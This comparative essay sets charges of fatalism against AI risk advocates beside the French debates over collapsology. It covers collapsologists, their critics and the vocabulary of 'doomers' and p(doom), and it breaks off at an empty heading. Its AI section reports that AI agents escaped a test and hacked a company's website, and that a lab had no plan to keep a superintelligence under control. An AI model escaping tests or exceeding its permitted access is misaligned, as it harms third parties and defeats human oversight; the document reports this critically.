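# Charges of fatalism against AI risk advocates compared with the French debates over collapse

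## Two debates about announced catastrophe, and the words used in them

AI risk advocates argue publicly that advanced artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or a comparable disaster, and they want governments, companies or researchers to prevent it. Their opponents often call them doomers and accuse them of fatalism, the belief that an outcome will come about whatever anyone does. A group of French writers faced a similar accusation earlier, when they announced from about 2015 that industrial society was heading for collapse. Philosophers, socialists and other ecologists attacked them for it, and some people defended them in response.

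The French debate is older, and its participants argued at length about what it means to call a catastrophe certain and whether doing so helps prevent it. Their arguments may also apply to AI, though the two dangers differ in important ways. The comparison is this report's own and does not build on any earlier published work comparing the two debates.

### Collapsology and enlightened catastrophism

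Pablo Servigne and Raphaël Stevens coined the word collapsology in their book *Comment tout peut s'effondrer* (2015), later published in English as *How Everything Can Collapse*. Gillouard (2020), in *L'éthique en temps de catastrophe*, quotes their definition of it as a cross-disciplinary study of the collapse of industrial civilization and what might follow, based on reason, intuition and established scientific work.

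Collapsologists tell many versions of their story, which Citton and Rasmi (2020) reduce to a common outline in *Générations collapsonautes*. Rich societies live by extracting resources they do not renew, and they do not contain the damage, above all to the climate and other species. Their systems of production and supply now span the planet and depend on one another so closely that a failure in one place can set off failures elsewhere. A large shock, such as a general banking crash, a nuclear accident or a break in the energy supply, is therefore more and more likely to bring down the whole infrastructure fairly soon. More than half of humanity lives in cities and depends on that infrastructure for water, food, power and heating. Severe shortages would follow within days or weeks, panic and predation would soon follow them, and many people might die.

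Yves Cochet, a former French environment minister and a leading collapsologist, defined collapse as a process that ends with services regulated by law no longer meeting the basic needs of most of the population (water, food, housing, clothing and energy). Citton and Rasmi regard this as the most minimal definition. It describes the end of a form of society. Cochet expected people to survive in smaller numbers, in local communities that were more self-reliant and more equal, and other collapsologists have hoped for a better society afterward.

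Collapsologists differ in how sure they are that collapse is coming. Servigne and Stevens wrote that it would be very hard to avoid and that people could only try to soften some of its effects. Cochet called it possible from 2020, probable in 2025 and certain around 2030, give or take a few years. But collapsologists ask their readers to accept that collapse is coming and to prepare for it, whereas most environmental campaigners describe a disaster in order to stop it.

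The idea sold well. Citton and Rasmi, who finished their book in the summer of 2019, describe a whole shelf of collapse books in a large Paris bookshop and metro advertisements for a sequel that Servigne and Stevens wrote with Gauthier Chapelle. A public appeal to launch a new quarterly on collapse and renewal reached its €50,000 target in three days and raised €167,585 in under two months.

Enlightened catastrophism is older than collapsology and has a different aim. It starts from the German philosopher Hans Jonas's 1979 argument that people make a prophecy of doom so that it will not come true. The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy took this up in his 2002 book, *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé*. He doubted that fear would have the effect Jonas wanted, because people who know that a disaster is possible still do not believe in it. His remedy was to treat the catastrophe as part of a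 fixed future, so that it becomes credible and people stay vigilant enough to keep putting it off. In the formula that Gillouard reproduces, the image of the future must be repellent and believable enough to prompt the actions that would prevent it, "à un accident près" (barring an accident). Whether anyone can believe that a disaster is both fated and preventable is disputed.

Dupuy's position is easy to confuse with that of the collapsologists, since both speak of catastrophe as settled and invoke Jonas, but Dupuy rejects the association. In *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur* (2020), he grants that the collapsologists' cause is just but finds their message badly flawed as philosophy, because they announce a doom without using the announcement to escape it. The philosopher Catherine Larrère separated the positions in much the same way in an interview with IHU Unisinos (2020). She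 grouped Jonas and Dupuy as thinkers who include the disaster in their projections in order to avoid it, and placed the collapsologists in a separate category.

### Who AI risk advocates are and what they fear

The central fear is that companies will build AI systems that are more capable than people and pursue aims that exclude human interests. Tom Bibby of PauseAI, a campaign group, compares this to how humans treat animals. In Zeta Luiss' *The growing fear of superhuman AI*, he says that human dominance has been good for dogs and terrible for pigs, which cannot fight back and have something people want. A more intelligent species might put humans in the pigs' position. PauseAI held protests in February 2025 in cities including London, Berlin, Kinshasa and Melbourne. It demands international regulation but does not ask for a total ban on AI.

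Many advocates have little to do with street protest. In 2023 a long list of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement, reprinted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024), that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. One signatory was Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which was building some of the most advanced AI systems in the world. In September 2026 Euronews' *Les alarmistes face aux partisans* (2026) began its list of protagonists with two chief executives: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, who dismissed such fears. Critics have emphasized that some of the people who give the warning also make the technology they warn about.

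People at the other end believe in near-certain doom, the view that catastrophe is overwhelmingly likely, either outright or if someone builds superhuman AI by present methods. The best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization in California. These advocates also campaign for prevention, which they expect to fail but think is worth attempting.

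### What "doomer" has meant

By 2008, people were using the word "doomer" on internet forums about peak oil, the point at which world oil production would start to decline. Those who called themselves doomers expected society to break down. Some had given up, but many still took action. One of them, the Canadian Paul Chefurka, ran a website that urged readers to eat lower on the food chain, refit their homes and think twice about having children.

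The second attitude stuck. In September 2018 users of the message board 4chan began to circulate a cartoon of "the Doomer", a man in his twenties with a dark beanie and a cigarette who has stopped trying at anything because he thinks the world is finished. A year later the novelist Jonathan Franzen argued in the *New Yorker* that it was too late to avert climate catastrophe, and commentary on his essay introduced the word to general readers. The climate scientist Michael Mann criticised such writing as "doomist". His main target was the British academic Jem Bendell, whose paper *Deep Adaptation* (2018) told readers to prepare for the breakdown of society. Mann thought it led to the same inaction as climate denial. Bendell later wrote the foreword to the English edition of Servigne and Stevens. In the climate debate, then, a doomer is someone who thinks it is too late, and the collapsologists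 are close to the people critics call doomers.

The meaning of "doomer" shifted when the word was applied to AI. The full headline of DW's *AI* (2023), a report on the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, had "doomers" at odds with "tech bosses". That same month, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and then took him back, and commentators sorted the parties into two camps. Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Thinking Data & AI Ethics* describes them as "AI boomers", who are eager to hasten the benefits, and "AI doomers", who worry that advanced AI may threaten humanity's survival. This description does not imply that it is too late. By September 2026, when a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, the word was widely used again. Baba Aissa (2026), in *Ils prédisent l'apocalypse par l'IA, c'est quoi les AI doomers ?*, explained to French readers that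 a term from meme culture now referred to a real school of thought with adherents inside the largest laboratories.

Translators have struggled with the word "doomer". Euronews's English article on Amodei and Huang described a contest between doomers and boosters. For "doomers", the French edition has "alarmistes" and the Portuguese edition has "céticos" (sceptics), though "AI sceptics" in English usually means people who doubt that AI can do very much.

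Most people called "doomers" did not choose the label. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites it as an example of the name-calling that has made the online argument tribal. The label also covers a wide range of opinion. An essay on the LessWrong forum, *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public*, names Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Stuart Russell as examples of a single camp. AISafety.info's *What is an "AI doomer"?*, a short explainer by a group that takes the risk seriously, lists three meanings. A doomer may be someone who thinks extinction plausible enough to justify sacrifices to prevent it, someone who thinks it highly probable but still worth fighting, or someone who thinks it inevitable and not worth trying to prevent. According to AISafety.info, the last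 meaning is common in discussions of climate but rarely fits anyone in the AI debate. Readers who know the word from climate politics will therefore tend to assume that an AI "doomer" thinks it is too late to act, even if that person has said only that AI is dangerous.

People in AI safety use p(doom) for a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk, has proposed names for four bands of p(doom). The names refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work that people can.

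| Stated p(doom) | Bensinger's name |
|---|---|
| Below 2% | AGI risk fractionalist |
| About 2 to 20% | AGI-wary |
| About 20 to 80% | AGI-alarmed |
| Above 80% | AGI-grim |

Someone who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 5% and someone who puts it at 95% can both be called doomers. But the first thinks things will very probably turn out well, and is more like a homeowner buying fire insurance than a prophet. Bensinger also suggests separate words for views about whether and when to build AGI, because calling someone a doomer confuses these views with their estimate of the risk. A person at 5% may want a worldwide halt because they think nobody should run such a risk with everyone's lives, while a person at 50% may work at an AI lab, hoping to improve the odds from inside.

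The bands have their own weakness, because a probability means little without its condition. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 95% if someone builds superhuman AI with present methods, puts the chance that someone does so at 60%, and thinks the danger is negligible otherwise. Her overall figure is 0.95 × 0.60, or 57%. She is AGI-grim on the conditional question but only AGI-alarmed on the overall one, because she sees a 40% chance that nobody builds such a system. If a newspaper prints the 95% without the condition, she appears to believe that catastrophe can't be avoided.

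### Four things in the charge of fatalism

When critics call a warning fatalistic, they may mean high probability, certainty, inevitability regardless of what anyone does, or resignation. These often occur together, but any of the first three can occur without resignation, as a medical case shows.

Suppose a doctor tells a woman with liver failure that eighty of every hundred patients in her condition die within a year. That is a high probability, but twenty survive the year, and the doctor has not yet told her how much treatment would change the figure.

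She may come to feel certain that she will die. That certainty is a state of mind, and it can rest on a belief about other people. If she knows that a transplant would save her but is convinced that no donor organ will arrive in time, she is sure she will die while believing that her death could have been prevented.

A patient's death from a disease is inevitable if no transplant, drug or change of habits can prevent it, whether or not she is certain of this. She may think there is an even chance that her illness is untreatable, and still have every reason to try treatment in case it works.

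Resignation is a matter of conduct. A patient with poor odds is resigned if she stops taking her medicine and misses her appointments. Patients with much better odds sometimes do the same out of exhaustion, while others with an incurable illness join a drug trial, arrange pain relief and put their children's affairs in order.

The French texts mix claims that collapse is certain with claims that it is inevitable, which helps explain why readers disagree about them. Dupuy quotes two sentences from Cochet's 2019 book. One calls the collapse certain around 2030. The other says that human beings, however powerful, can now change the fatal course only at the margin, which is a claim of inevitability or very near it. Dupuy complains that some collapsologists treat "certain" and "necessary" as the same thing. He calls a future event necessary if it cannot fail to happen, and a person can be certain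 of an event without believing that. Servigne and Stevens are harder to place. They write that collapse will be difficult to avoid, but Gillouard cites another passage from the same book in which they call it certain, and for that reason not tragic, because saying so opens the possibility of avoiding catastrophic consequences. On this reading, they are sure of the collapse but think that how much it will harm people is still open.

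Gillouard is mainly interested in the claim that believing a catastrophe is inevitable leads to resignation, and he offers the French philosopher Simone Weil as a counterexample. In 1934 she predicted that the social machine of modern civilization would break down. She wrote to a pupil that no action was possible for people like them, but that they could and must still do positive work to prepare for whatever came next. She went on thinking and fighting against oppression until her death. Weil was exceptional, so her case doesn't show how most people react, but it does show that the belief doesn't always lead to resignation.

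The definitions used for AI can also blur the line between a claim about the world and a decision about how to act. The last of the three meanings that AISafety.info lists, "inevitable and not even worth trying to prevent", combines the two. The decision follows from the claim only if prevention is the only possible response.

### The three charges

The charge of despair is that announcements of catastrophe make people lose hope and stop acting. It concerns the effect on listeners, so it could be true even of a speaker who is not a fatalist. An audience may hear that the chance of catastrophe is 30% and give up. In France this was the objection people raised most readily. Gillouard reports that many people find the collapsologists' message defeatist, demobilizing and depoliticizing.

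Depoliticization means presenting a matter of choice, interest and power as a technical, natural or psychological one. Someone who describes collapse as a natural event may leave out who burned the fuel and who profited. The linguist Emily Bender, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the journalist Decca Muldowney make a similar complaint about AI. In *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (2026), they call doomers and boosters two sides of one coin because both believe that the development of AI is inevitable, which would leave voters and workers nothing to decide.

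The remaining charge is that the warnings serve an industry or some other interest. Bender and colleagues describe the fear of an AI apocalypse as "the narrative of Big Tech", and Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, writes of a campaign by billionaires to profit from the panic. In *IA : à qui profite la peur de la fin du monde ?*, written for the French outlet Blast, Benoit (2026) asks who gains from fear of the end of the world. He answers that a deliberately vague "existential risk" attracts investors, lets the AI giants write the rules and hides present harms such as energy use and threatened jobs. In France, works about collapse were sold by publishers, magazines and makers of web series, a modest trade by comparison, though Citton and Rasmi dwell on how odd it was for bookshops to mark books announcing collapse as staff favourites.

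One of these charges can be true of a warning while another is false. A warning might bring thousands of people into politics and still persuade investors that the technology is very valuable, or it might benefit nobody and leave its readers inactive.

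## What French critics said against collapsology, and what its defenders answered

Most of collapsology's French-language critics, several of them Belgian, shared its alarm about the state of the planet. In *La critique de la collapsologie*, his introduction to an anthology of their texts, Louart (2019) wrote that he did not want to deny or even play down the damage to living conditions on Earth. The activist Jérémie Cravatte (2019) began *L’effondrement, parlons-en…* with mass extinction, ruined soils and global warming, and credited the collapsologists with helping to force people to face them. He had once welcomed talk of collapse with relief, and offered his essay as self-criticism for people who felt the same way. The critics accepted the ecological facts but objected to the collapsologists' further claims that everything would come down together and that people should accept this.

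### Despair and powerlessness

Daniel Tanuro, a Belgian agronomist and ecosocialist, made an objection that does not depend on how serious the situation is. He himself called it extremely serious, and in La Libre Belgique's *La collapsologie est-elle une science?* (2019), an interviewer asked him what was wrong with saying so. He answered that even if people can no longer prevent the catastrophe, they can still limit it. He said it is never too late to fight, because there is a difference between 60 million deaths and 250 million.

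The argument holds even if collapse is certain, because the number of deaths is not yet fixed. Its force against the collapsologists is less clear, since Servigne and Stevens also hoped to soften some of the effects and differed from Tanuro mainly over means. Tanuro wanted a rapid, planned cut in production and transport, with public ownership of energy and credit. He found the collapsologists' wording unclear, but thought they always came back to founding small resilient communities. In Ballast's *Daniel Tanuro : « Collapsologie : toutes les dérives idéologiques sont possibles »* (2019), he argued that such communities could not carry out a transition that needs planning as well as local initiative.

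Tanuro also feared that belief in an inevitable collapse would sow resignation, and he saw a precedent on his own side. Between the wars, the Marxist Henryk Grossman had made a dogma of the idea that capitalism would break down automatically. Tanuro thought that capitalism would not fall by itself, and that parts of the ruling classes were already drawn to barbarous ways of saving themselves and their privileges. Waiting for the system to collapse, he argued, would leave them free to try. He did not object to pessimism itself, which he called a form of lucidity, provided that people spoke of catastrophes in the plural and the conditional.

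Cravatte blames the paralysis on collapsology's ambiguous call to accept that everything will fall in one block, like a building. He points out that many people feel better equipped once they know the ecological facts themselves. He quotes a reader of *Comment tout peut s'effondrer* who had two months of anxiety and insomnia and sobbed in the supermarket queue. Collapsologists tend to treat such reactions as stages of grief, he says, so a reader's distress almost confirms their diagnosis. In *Contre l'effondrement*, François Thoreau and Benedikte Zitouni (2018) tell similar stories of a friend now preoccupied with his own survival and of activists who left a lecture demoralized. Opponents of collapsology selected these anecdotes, which show that some people react this way but not how many.

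Servigne and Stevens had expected to be accused of pessimism. *Sesame* (2021) quotes their 2015 challenge to their accusers to show concretely where they were wrong. This answers a complaint about accuracy but not the charge of despair, since a correct forecast can also make people give up. *Sesame* itself objected that the analyses are performative, meaning that they steer readers towards individual strategies and so help bring about the behaviour they describe as reasonable.

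Some critics did question collapsology's accuracy. The philosopher Catherine Larrère and the agronomist and sociologist Raphaël Larrère, who published *Le pire n'est pas certain* ("The worst is not certain") in 2020, discussed it with André (2020). Raphaël Larrère disputes the inference that a civilization will collapse as a whole because it is tightly connected. He says complex systems are resilient as well as vulnerable, and parts with some independence can keep working when the whole is in trouble. A stock market crash would hurt rich countries far more than Burkina Faso, and a drought would do the reverse. Catherine Larrère adds that complexity makes prediction impossible, so nobody can infer from it that collapse is certain. *La collapsologie, une impasse réactionnaire* (Treillet, 2020) quotes the historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz at length. He argues that collapsologists conflate the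 disruption of the climate and of living species, which is established, with the exhaustion of fossil fuels, which keeps receding into the future. In his view, the tragedy is that fossil capitalism is thriving.

The Larrères also thought collapsology had grown out of despair and a confession of powerlessness. The data get worse every year and governments barely respond. Yves Cochet had concluded from his time as environment minister that nothing could be done, and the collapsologists considered the struggles of civil society just as futile. This reminded Raphaël Larrère of Margaret Thatcher's slogan that there is no alternative.

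Explaining where a belief came from does not show that it is false, and a collapsologist could reply that decades of failed climate policy are good evidence of powerlessness. Catherine Larrère largely concedes this at the global level, where she says there is reason to despair because nobody can enforce the 2015 Paris climate agreement. But she objects that collapsologists overlook states when they conclude that, if the global level fails, people can only fall back on the very local. The Covid-19 pandemic took different courses in different countries, and it showed how much depends on hospitals, trained staff and coordinated services, which no village can supply for itself.

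André asked the Larrères whether they had put the charge of demobilization to the collapsologists. They said the collapsologists had replied that people don't give up, because they come together to discuss collapse, and that people in the ZADs (*zones à défendre*, sites that protesters occupy to block a building project) believe in collapse and are plainly active. Catherine Larrère compared the meetings to Alcoholics Anonymous, which helps individuals stop drinking but has never solved alcoholism as a social problem. This is a fair answer to the first reply, which shows that believers have company but not that their meetings help solve the ecological problem. The ZADs are a better example, since occupying a site is political action, but they don't show that expecting collapse made anyone more likely to join. Raphaël Larrère said he didn't care whether the occupiers of Notre-Dame-des-Landes,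 the best-known ZAD, were collapsologists. He wanted to know how they practised democracy and dealt with the authorities.

Servigne, Stevens and Gauthier Chapelle gave a longer answer in their 2018 book, *Une autre fin du monde est possible* ("Another end of the world is possible"), which they wrote partly for readers whom the first book had left in shock. They compare humanity to a person who learns that she has an incurable disease. She does not necessarily sink into depression. After the shock, she may recover some capacity to act and try to make good use of the time left. Tanuro took this comparison as advice to accept the illness and stop fighting, which is a harsh reading, since the passage is about recovering from despair. The comparison is a reasonable reply to the claim that bad news must crush people. But it doesn't address his point about 60 million and 250 million deaths, because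 the patient can only live better with her disease, not change its course.

In *Face à l'effondrement*, the political scientist Luc Semal (2019) argued that the prospect of catastrophe can be a "democratic spur" that pushes a group to rethink its theories, practices and political projects. According to a review by Bello and Tasset (2021), he supported this by studying ecologists who had tried in the 1970s to make human survival a political question, many of whom stayed active through a long series of defeats. Between 2007 and 2012 he also followed, as a sympathizer, the French degrowth movement and the British Transition Towns, local groups that were preparing for life with much less oil.

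The Transition Towns had a method for handling fear. Organizers showed the public *The End of Suburbia* (2004), a film they expected to shock people, and then asked the audience how they felt. Knowing that the shock would wear off quickly, they next had people imagine together how their neighbourhood or town could live well without oil. The discussion drew on Cuba's loss of its oil supply in the early 1990s and on England's shortages in the 1940s. People who stayed involved could go on to write a local plan for using less energy.

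This reply answers the charge of despair, at least in its general form, because Semal could not have found these groups if talk of catastrophe always demobilized people. But Bello and Tasset point out that he found his subjects through activist networks, where he was unlikely to meet anyone who had heard the same message and withdrawn. Collapsology mostly reached people through the media, with no organizer there to involve them afterward. The activists of the 1970s had also placed the catastrophe in the middle of the next century and fought for future generations, whereas Cochet gave his readers about ten years.

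### How talk of collapse is supposed to take the politics out

Cravatte's political argument starts from the verb *s'effondrer* (to collapse), which collapsologists apply to biodiversity, public services and the economy alike. Like its English equivalent, the verb implies that things collapse by themselves, and Cravatte objects that somebody is destroying them. He also objects that the word covers both irreversible changes, such as the loss of species, and fully reversible ones, such as the rise of fascist movements or the growing power of finance.

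Cravatte's example is the banking crash, which many collapsologists expect to set off the general collapse. Large banks hold capital worth only about 5% of their balance sheets, so a fall in the value of their assets can quickly ruin them, and the losses spread to other banks that had lent to them. Cravatte accepts this but argues that what happens next depends on who pays. Small firms may pay by going bankrupt, the poor through austerity, or the banks' largest shareholders out of their fortunes, and each choice produces a very different society. Collapsologists leave this out and go straight from the crash to empty shops. Tanuro makes the same point about the losses that would follow if energy companies had to leave their coal and oil in the ground. In a passage that Treillet quotes, he says that no law of nature requires the rest of society to pay for those losses.

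Cravatte is just as suspicious of the word "we". Collapsologists often say that we are all in the same boat, and some add that we are all to blame. Paul Chefurka, a peak-oil doomer whom many of them cite, asked people to stop blaming others, even chief executives and politicians. Cochet expected the rich to go down with everybody else. Cravatte answers that scarcity did not make Parisians equal during the siege of 1870. The population was on rations and many died of want and smallpox, while the wealthiest kept eating meat in smart restaurants, eventually including the animals from the zoo. If everyone were in the same position, nobody would have an interest in keeping things as they are, and the only task left would be to make people aware of the danger. Cravatte thinks that the powerful are already aware of it and have good reasons to resist change.

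Both habits affect what collapsologists ask people to accept when they tell them to mourn the world they know. Cravatte asks which parts of that world they mean. Cheap oil may be gone for good, but social security disappears only if a government dismantles it. In Greece, after the debt crisis, a steep rise in the tax on heating oil led households to burn furniture and wood from the city, and many people poisoned themselves with the fumes. An observer could see this as a foretaste of life after collapse or as the result of a tax. Cravatte complains that collapsologists have no way to tell the two apart, and considers the distinction essential.

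Critics also objected to the remedies collapsologists proposed. Servigne, Stevens and Chapelle wrote that before acting, or even proposing action, there was more to understand and an inner path to travel. Cravatte finds this patronizing, and thinks people come to understand a situation by acting in it. He likes the idea of small self-reliant communities but notes that most people have no land and depend on a job, so they could only form such communities through collective struggles over property and work, which collapsologists hardly mention. Treillet similarly worries about who would run the schools, the health system and the transport network. She borrows Tanuro's image of a train heading for a wall, in which collapsologists advise people to jump off rather than try to stop it.

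Treillet, an economist writing for the campaign group Attac, traces all this to the near absence of capitalism from *Comment tout peut s'effondrer*. By her count, the word "capitalism" first appears on page 176 and occurs only twice in the book, once in a quotation. She also found no account of how the accumulation of capital speeds up the destruction, without which the term "thermo-industrial civilization" covers only machines and fuel. This is stronger evidence than the word count, since an author can describe a system without naming it.

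Thoreau and Zitouni thought that adding the missing chapter would make things worse. They describe the story of collapse as a machine that absorbs anything that might support or threaten it. Its tellers can declare themselves feminists and add chapters on gender and colonialism without changing the story. In their view, it lacks particular people. This "story without people" addresses a generic public that is still fairly comfortable and has something to lose. The Sioux of Standing Rock, the Krenak of Brazil's Rio Doce valley and the British coal miners under Thatcher have already lost their worlds, each in a different way. Thoreau and Zitouni also looked at campaign websites they considered offshoots of collapsology, which ranked a long and bitter fight against an open-pit mine in Germany alongside buying organic vegetables.

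Their description fits some of the exchanges. Cravatte notes that collapsologists like to cite Chefurka's ladder of awareness, on which people climb from deep sleep to the insight that all problems form one inextricable predicament. On this scale, a person who keeps insisting on class is stuck on the fourth rung of five. Collapsologists can then treat the objection as a symptom of limited awareness instead of answering it. But Thoreau and Zitouni's own charge has a related fault. If collapsologists are at fault both for leaving out colonialism and for including it, no change to the book's treatment of colonialism could satisfy these critics. Thoreau and Zitouni do name one concession that would satisfy them, which is for collapsologists to admit that theirs is a partial view, from one world among many.

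Servigne answered the complaint about capitalism in an interview with the journal *Contretemps*, which Treillet quotes. He distinguished the situation from its causes and from what to do about it. He said the book was meant to stay as close as possible to the facts, whereas on causes "everyone has their own theory" and people immediately start squabbling. He added that this neutrality had brought invitations from Catholic priests, soldiers and the Belgian and Swiss employers' federations.

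Servigne's reason for the omission makes sense, since a book that opened with the crimes of capital would have lost some of those audiences. But it concedes the critics' charge that collapsologists leave out causes because causes are contentious. He also cannot separate the causes from the remedies, since anyone who asks what to do has to know what is doing the damage. Other collapsologists said that someone else should do the political analysis, or that they would get to it soon. Cravatte replied that what they were already saying had political effects.

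Cravatte exempts from his criticism two people close to collapsology, the geographer Renaud Duterme and the writer Corinne Morel Darleux, who had put inequality at the centre of their work from the start. Morel Darleux argued that the simpler, more cooperative life that collapsologists recommend is worth fighting for whether or not the collapse happens. Her reply meets the charge, because it doesn't ask anyone to accept a fate and it leaves plenty to fight about. But her argument barely depends on collapse, so an ecologist who thought collapse unlikely could agree with all of it.

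Semal's evidence is less helpful on this charge than on despair, because people can meet every week and write a plan for their town without asking who owns the land around it. Bello and Tasset observe that the Transition Towns preach unity in the face of coming shocks and avoid open conflict with political and economic institutions, which has led some researchers to call them "post-political". They think Semal, too, leaves class aside.

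### Catastrophe in the service of administration

René Riesel and Jaime Semprun made a harsher argument in their 2008 book *Catastrophisme, administration du désastre et soumission durable*, published seven years before the word collapsology existed. The title's last two words, "sustainable submission", play on *développement durable*, the French for sustainable development. Riesel and Semprun were radical opponents of industrial society and did not doubt the damage it was doing. They objected to official catastrophism, the ecological alarm that governments, experts and the media had by then taken up, because they thought it prepares people to accept bureaucratic management. Once everyone believes that survival is at stake, they argued, new controls and restrictions seem necessary, the people who administer them seem indispensable, and people stop asking whether to keep industrial society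 at all.

This is the closest French counterpart to the charge that warnings about AI are hype for the AI industry. Both accusations are that a warning that sounds like an attack on the existing order strengthens those in charge of it, and that the people who helped create the danger present themselves as the only ones able to handle it. The complaint that authors and magazines make money out of collapse is a weaker parallel, because publishers did not cause the ecological crisis and do not offer to manage it.

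The supposed gain to the powerful differs in the two cases. An AI company can attract investors by using the supposed danger of its product as evidence of the product's power. Oil companies do not raise money by warning that their fuel will end civilization. Riesel and Semprun argue instead that the state and its experts gain obedience.

Ten years later Thoreau and Zitouni made a similar argument against the collapsologists. They described them as intellectual companions of the UN's climate panel and the Club of Rome, which commissioned the 1972 report *The Limits to Growth*. They wrote that such bodies draw curves for the whole planet so that governments can steer it better, and that telling a story at that scale leaves people's collective future to would-be pilots of Spaceship Earth. Cravatte called the collapsologists' presentation catastrophist but quite harmless to those in power, and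 said the mainstream media liked it for that reason. He also compared their talk of renouncing comfort to Emmanuel Macron's New Year's address for 2019, in which the president told the French that they had been living in denial and could not work less and earn more.

The charge fits official climate policy better than it fits Servigne or Cochet, who expected the state to fail and told people to prepare to live without it. That message does little to win support for administrators. The charge is also hard to reconcile with Tanuro's and the Larrères' complaint that collapsologists neglect planning and the state. Treillet's version avoids the difficulty. She argues that collapsologists encourage people to look after their families and immediate communities, so governments meet less opposition as they go on privatizing services and dismantling social protection. Collapsologists could serve power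 in this way without sympathizing with it or helping governments to manage anything. But her argument requires that people withdraw from politics, so it holds only if the charge of despair does too.

Servigne took his invitations from employers and soldiers as a sign that the book was neutral, while his critics saw them as a sign that it threatened nobody. The invitations prove neither, since employers may want to hear about a risk to their business from whoever seems to understand it.

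### Two defences of the whole enterprise

In *Les Collapsologues et leurs ennemis*, the political scientist Bruno Villalba (2021) set out to answer the critics point by point. He counted about ten arguments shared by conservatives and progressives. Both camps held that collapsology is irrational, that its authors have no standing, that it reduces politics to childish psychology, resembles a sect, is reactionary or apolitical, and leaves people unable to act. Villalba concluded that many of these objections are unfounded because the critics never properly demonstrate them.

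His argument has merit. On the disabling effect in particular, the critics cited a few distressed readers and otherwise relied on confident claims about psychology. The geographer Sylvie Brunel, whom La Libre Belgique quotes as a dissenting voice, said that collapsology's only effect was to demobilize people, and Semal's activists are enough to refute that. The charge of sectarian religiosity has even less bearing on whether supply chains will hold. But a badly argued objection may still be true, and the charge of depoliticization rests mostly on what the books contain, which anyone can check, rather than on guesses about readers. Servigne's own explanation also supports it. Villalba did not clear the collapsologists of every charge either, and he pointed out gaps in their theory and activism.

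He proposed reading the collapsologists in the spirit of Dupuy, as people who declare that it is too late in order to provoke others into acting. On that reading, the charge of fatalism would be wrong. But the reading is generous to authors who mostly told people to prepare for collapse, and Dupuy himself does not share it.

The other defence treats collapse as an exercise of imagination rather than a forecast. It draws on Darko Suvin, a theorist of science fiction, who said that the genre works by "cognitive estrangement". A story changes something large about the world and explains the change in a way the reader can accept as possible, unlike the magic in a fantasy novel, so that her own world comes to seem strange. Books about collapse do this with taps and supermarkets. A reader who has imagined the tap running dry notices the river, the pumps and the power station that she had never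 thought about. When she then reads Cochet's description of life after the collapse, with carthorses, local food and small self-governing communities, she may also notice that nothing forces people to live as they do now.

On this reading, collapse is not a prediction, so it gives nobody grounds to give up. The defence also concedes most of what the critics said. It grants that some versions of the collapse thesis are factually wrong, politically unproductive and unjust to people outside Europe and North America, and it defends only the exercise. It is a persuasive account of what readers can get from these books, but it does not support what the collapsologists claimed. Cochet gave dates, Servigne and Stevens offered their work as science, and people who lost sleep over their books thought they were reading about the future.

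Cravatte had already proposed something close to this compromise. Collapsologists like to say that the shops would be empty within three days if the oil stopped. He thought this claim showed very effectively how little food a city produces for itself, and wanted them to present it as a theoretical illustration. In reality, he expected that some shelves would be restocked less and less often, that power cuts would come and go, and that drivers who could afford petrol at four euros a litre would keep driving.

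## Critics of AI doom warnings: despair, lost politics and industry hype

French readers learned about collapsology over several years, mostly through books and the media. In September 2026, millions of people learned within a few days that leading AI researchers give numerical estimates of the chance of human extinction, and critics objected just as quickly.

### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI earnestly believed that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

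Anthropic did not contradict Coxon. Its Alignment Science lead, Evan Hubinger, confirmed that he and his colleagues believed this. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), he put the odds of extinction within ten years at over 10% and said the company still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control. Chief executive Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published a plan to keep building. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) concluded that the two men had never been arguing about the facts.

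Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four earlier warnings like Coxon's, starting with Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google in 2023. Jan Leike's very similar resignation post from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, while Coxon's passed 100 million within days. Lichtenberg thinks the timing helped, since Americans had turned against data centres earlier in the year. People also had new reasons to worry about AI itself. In July, OpenAI had reported that some of its agents escaped a test and hacked the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, recounts similar admissions from Anthropic and Meta.

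Many journalists disliked the thread. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon named no project to shut down, proposed no law and produced no documents, and so was more likely to create anxiety than change. She quotes the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "fomenting fear" that would lead to terrible policy. Coxon mainly appealed to other researchers in the labs, asking them to consider whether to stay quiet or call for different conditions. He gave nearly all his other readers nothing to do. The Transition Towns had shown people a frightening film and then kept them in the room to plan. Nobody helped Coxon's readers in this way. Tenbarge, who shared a sceptical post about the affair, received many messages from anxious people.

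The warning frightened individual readers without giving them anything to do, but it prompted some politicians to respond. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", a former British Treasury minister wanted a multinational treaty on superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development.

Other critics questioned motives. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a possible valuation of $2 trillion, and many people took Hubinger's post for either a public relations blunder or deliberate fear marketing. Fear marketing is a poor explanation for Coxon, who gave up his equity in Anthropic to leave, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. That counts against personal greed, though it doesn't show what Anthropic gained.

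### Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander

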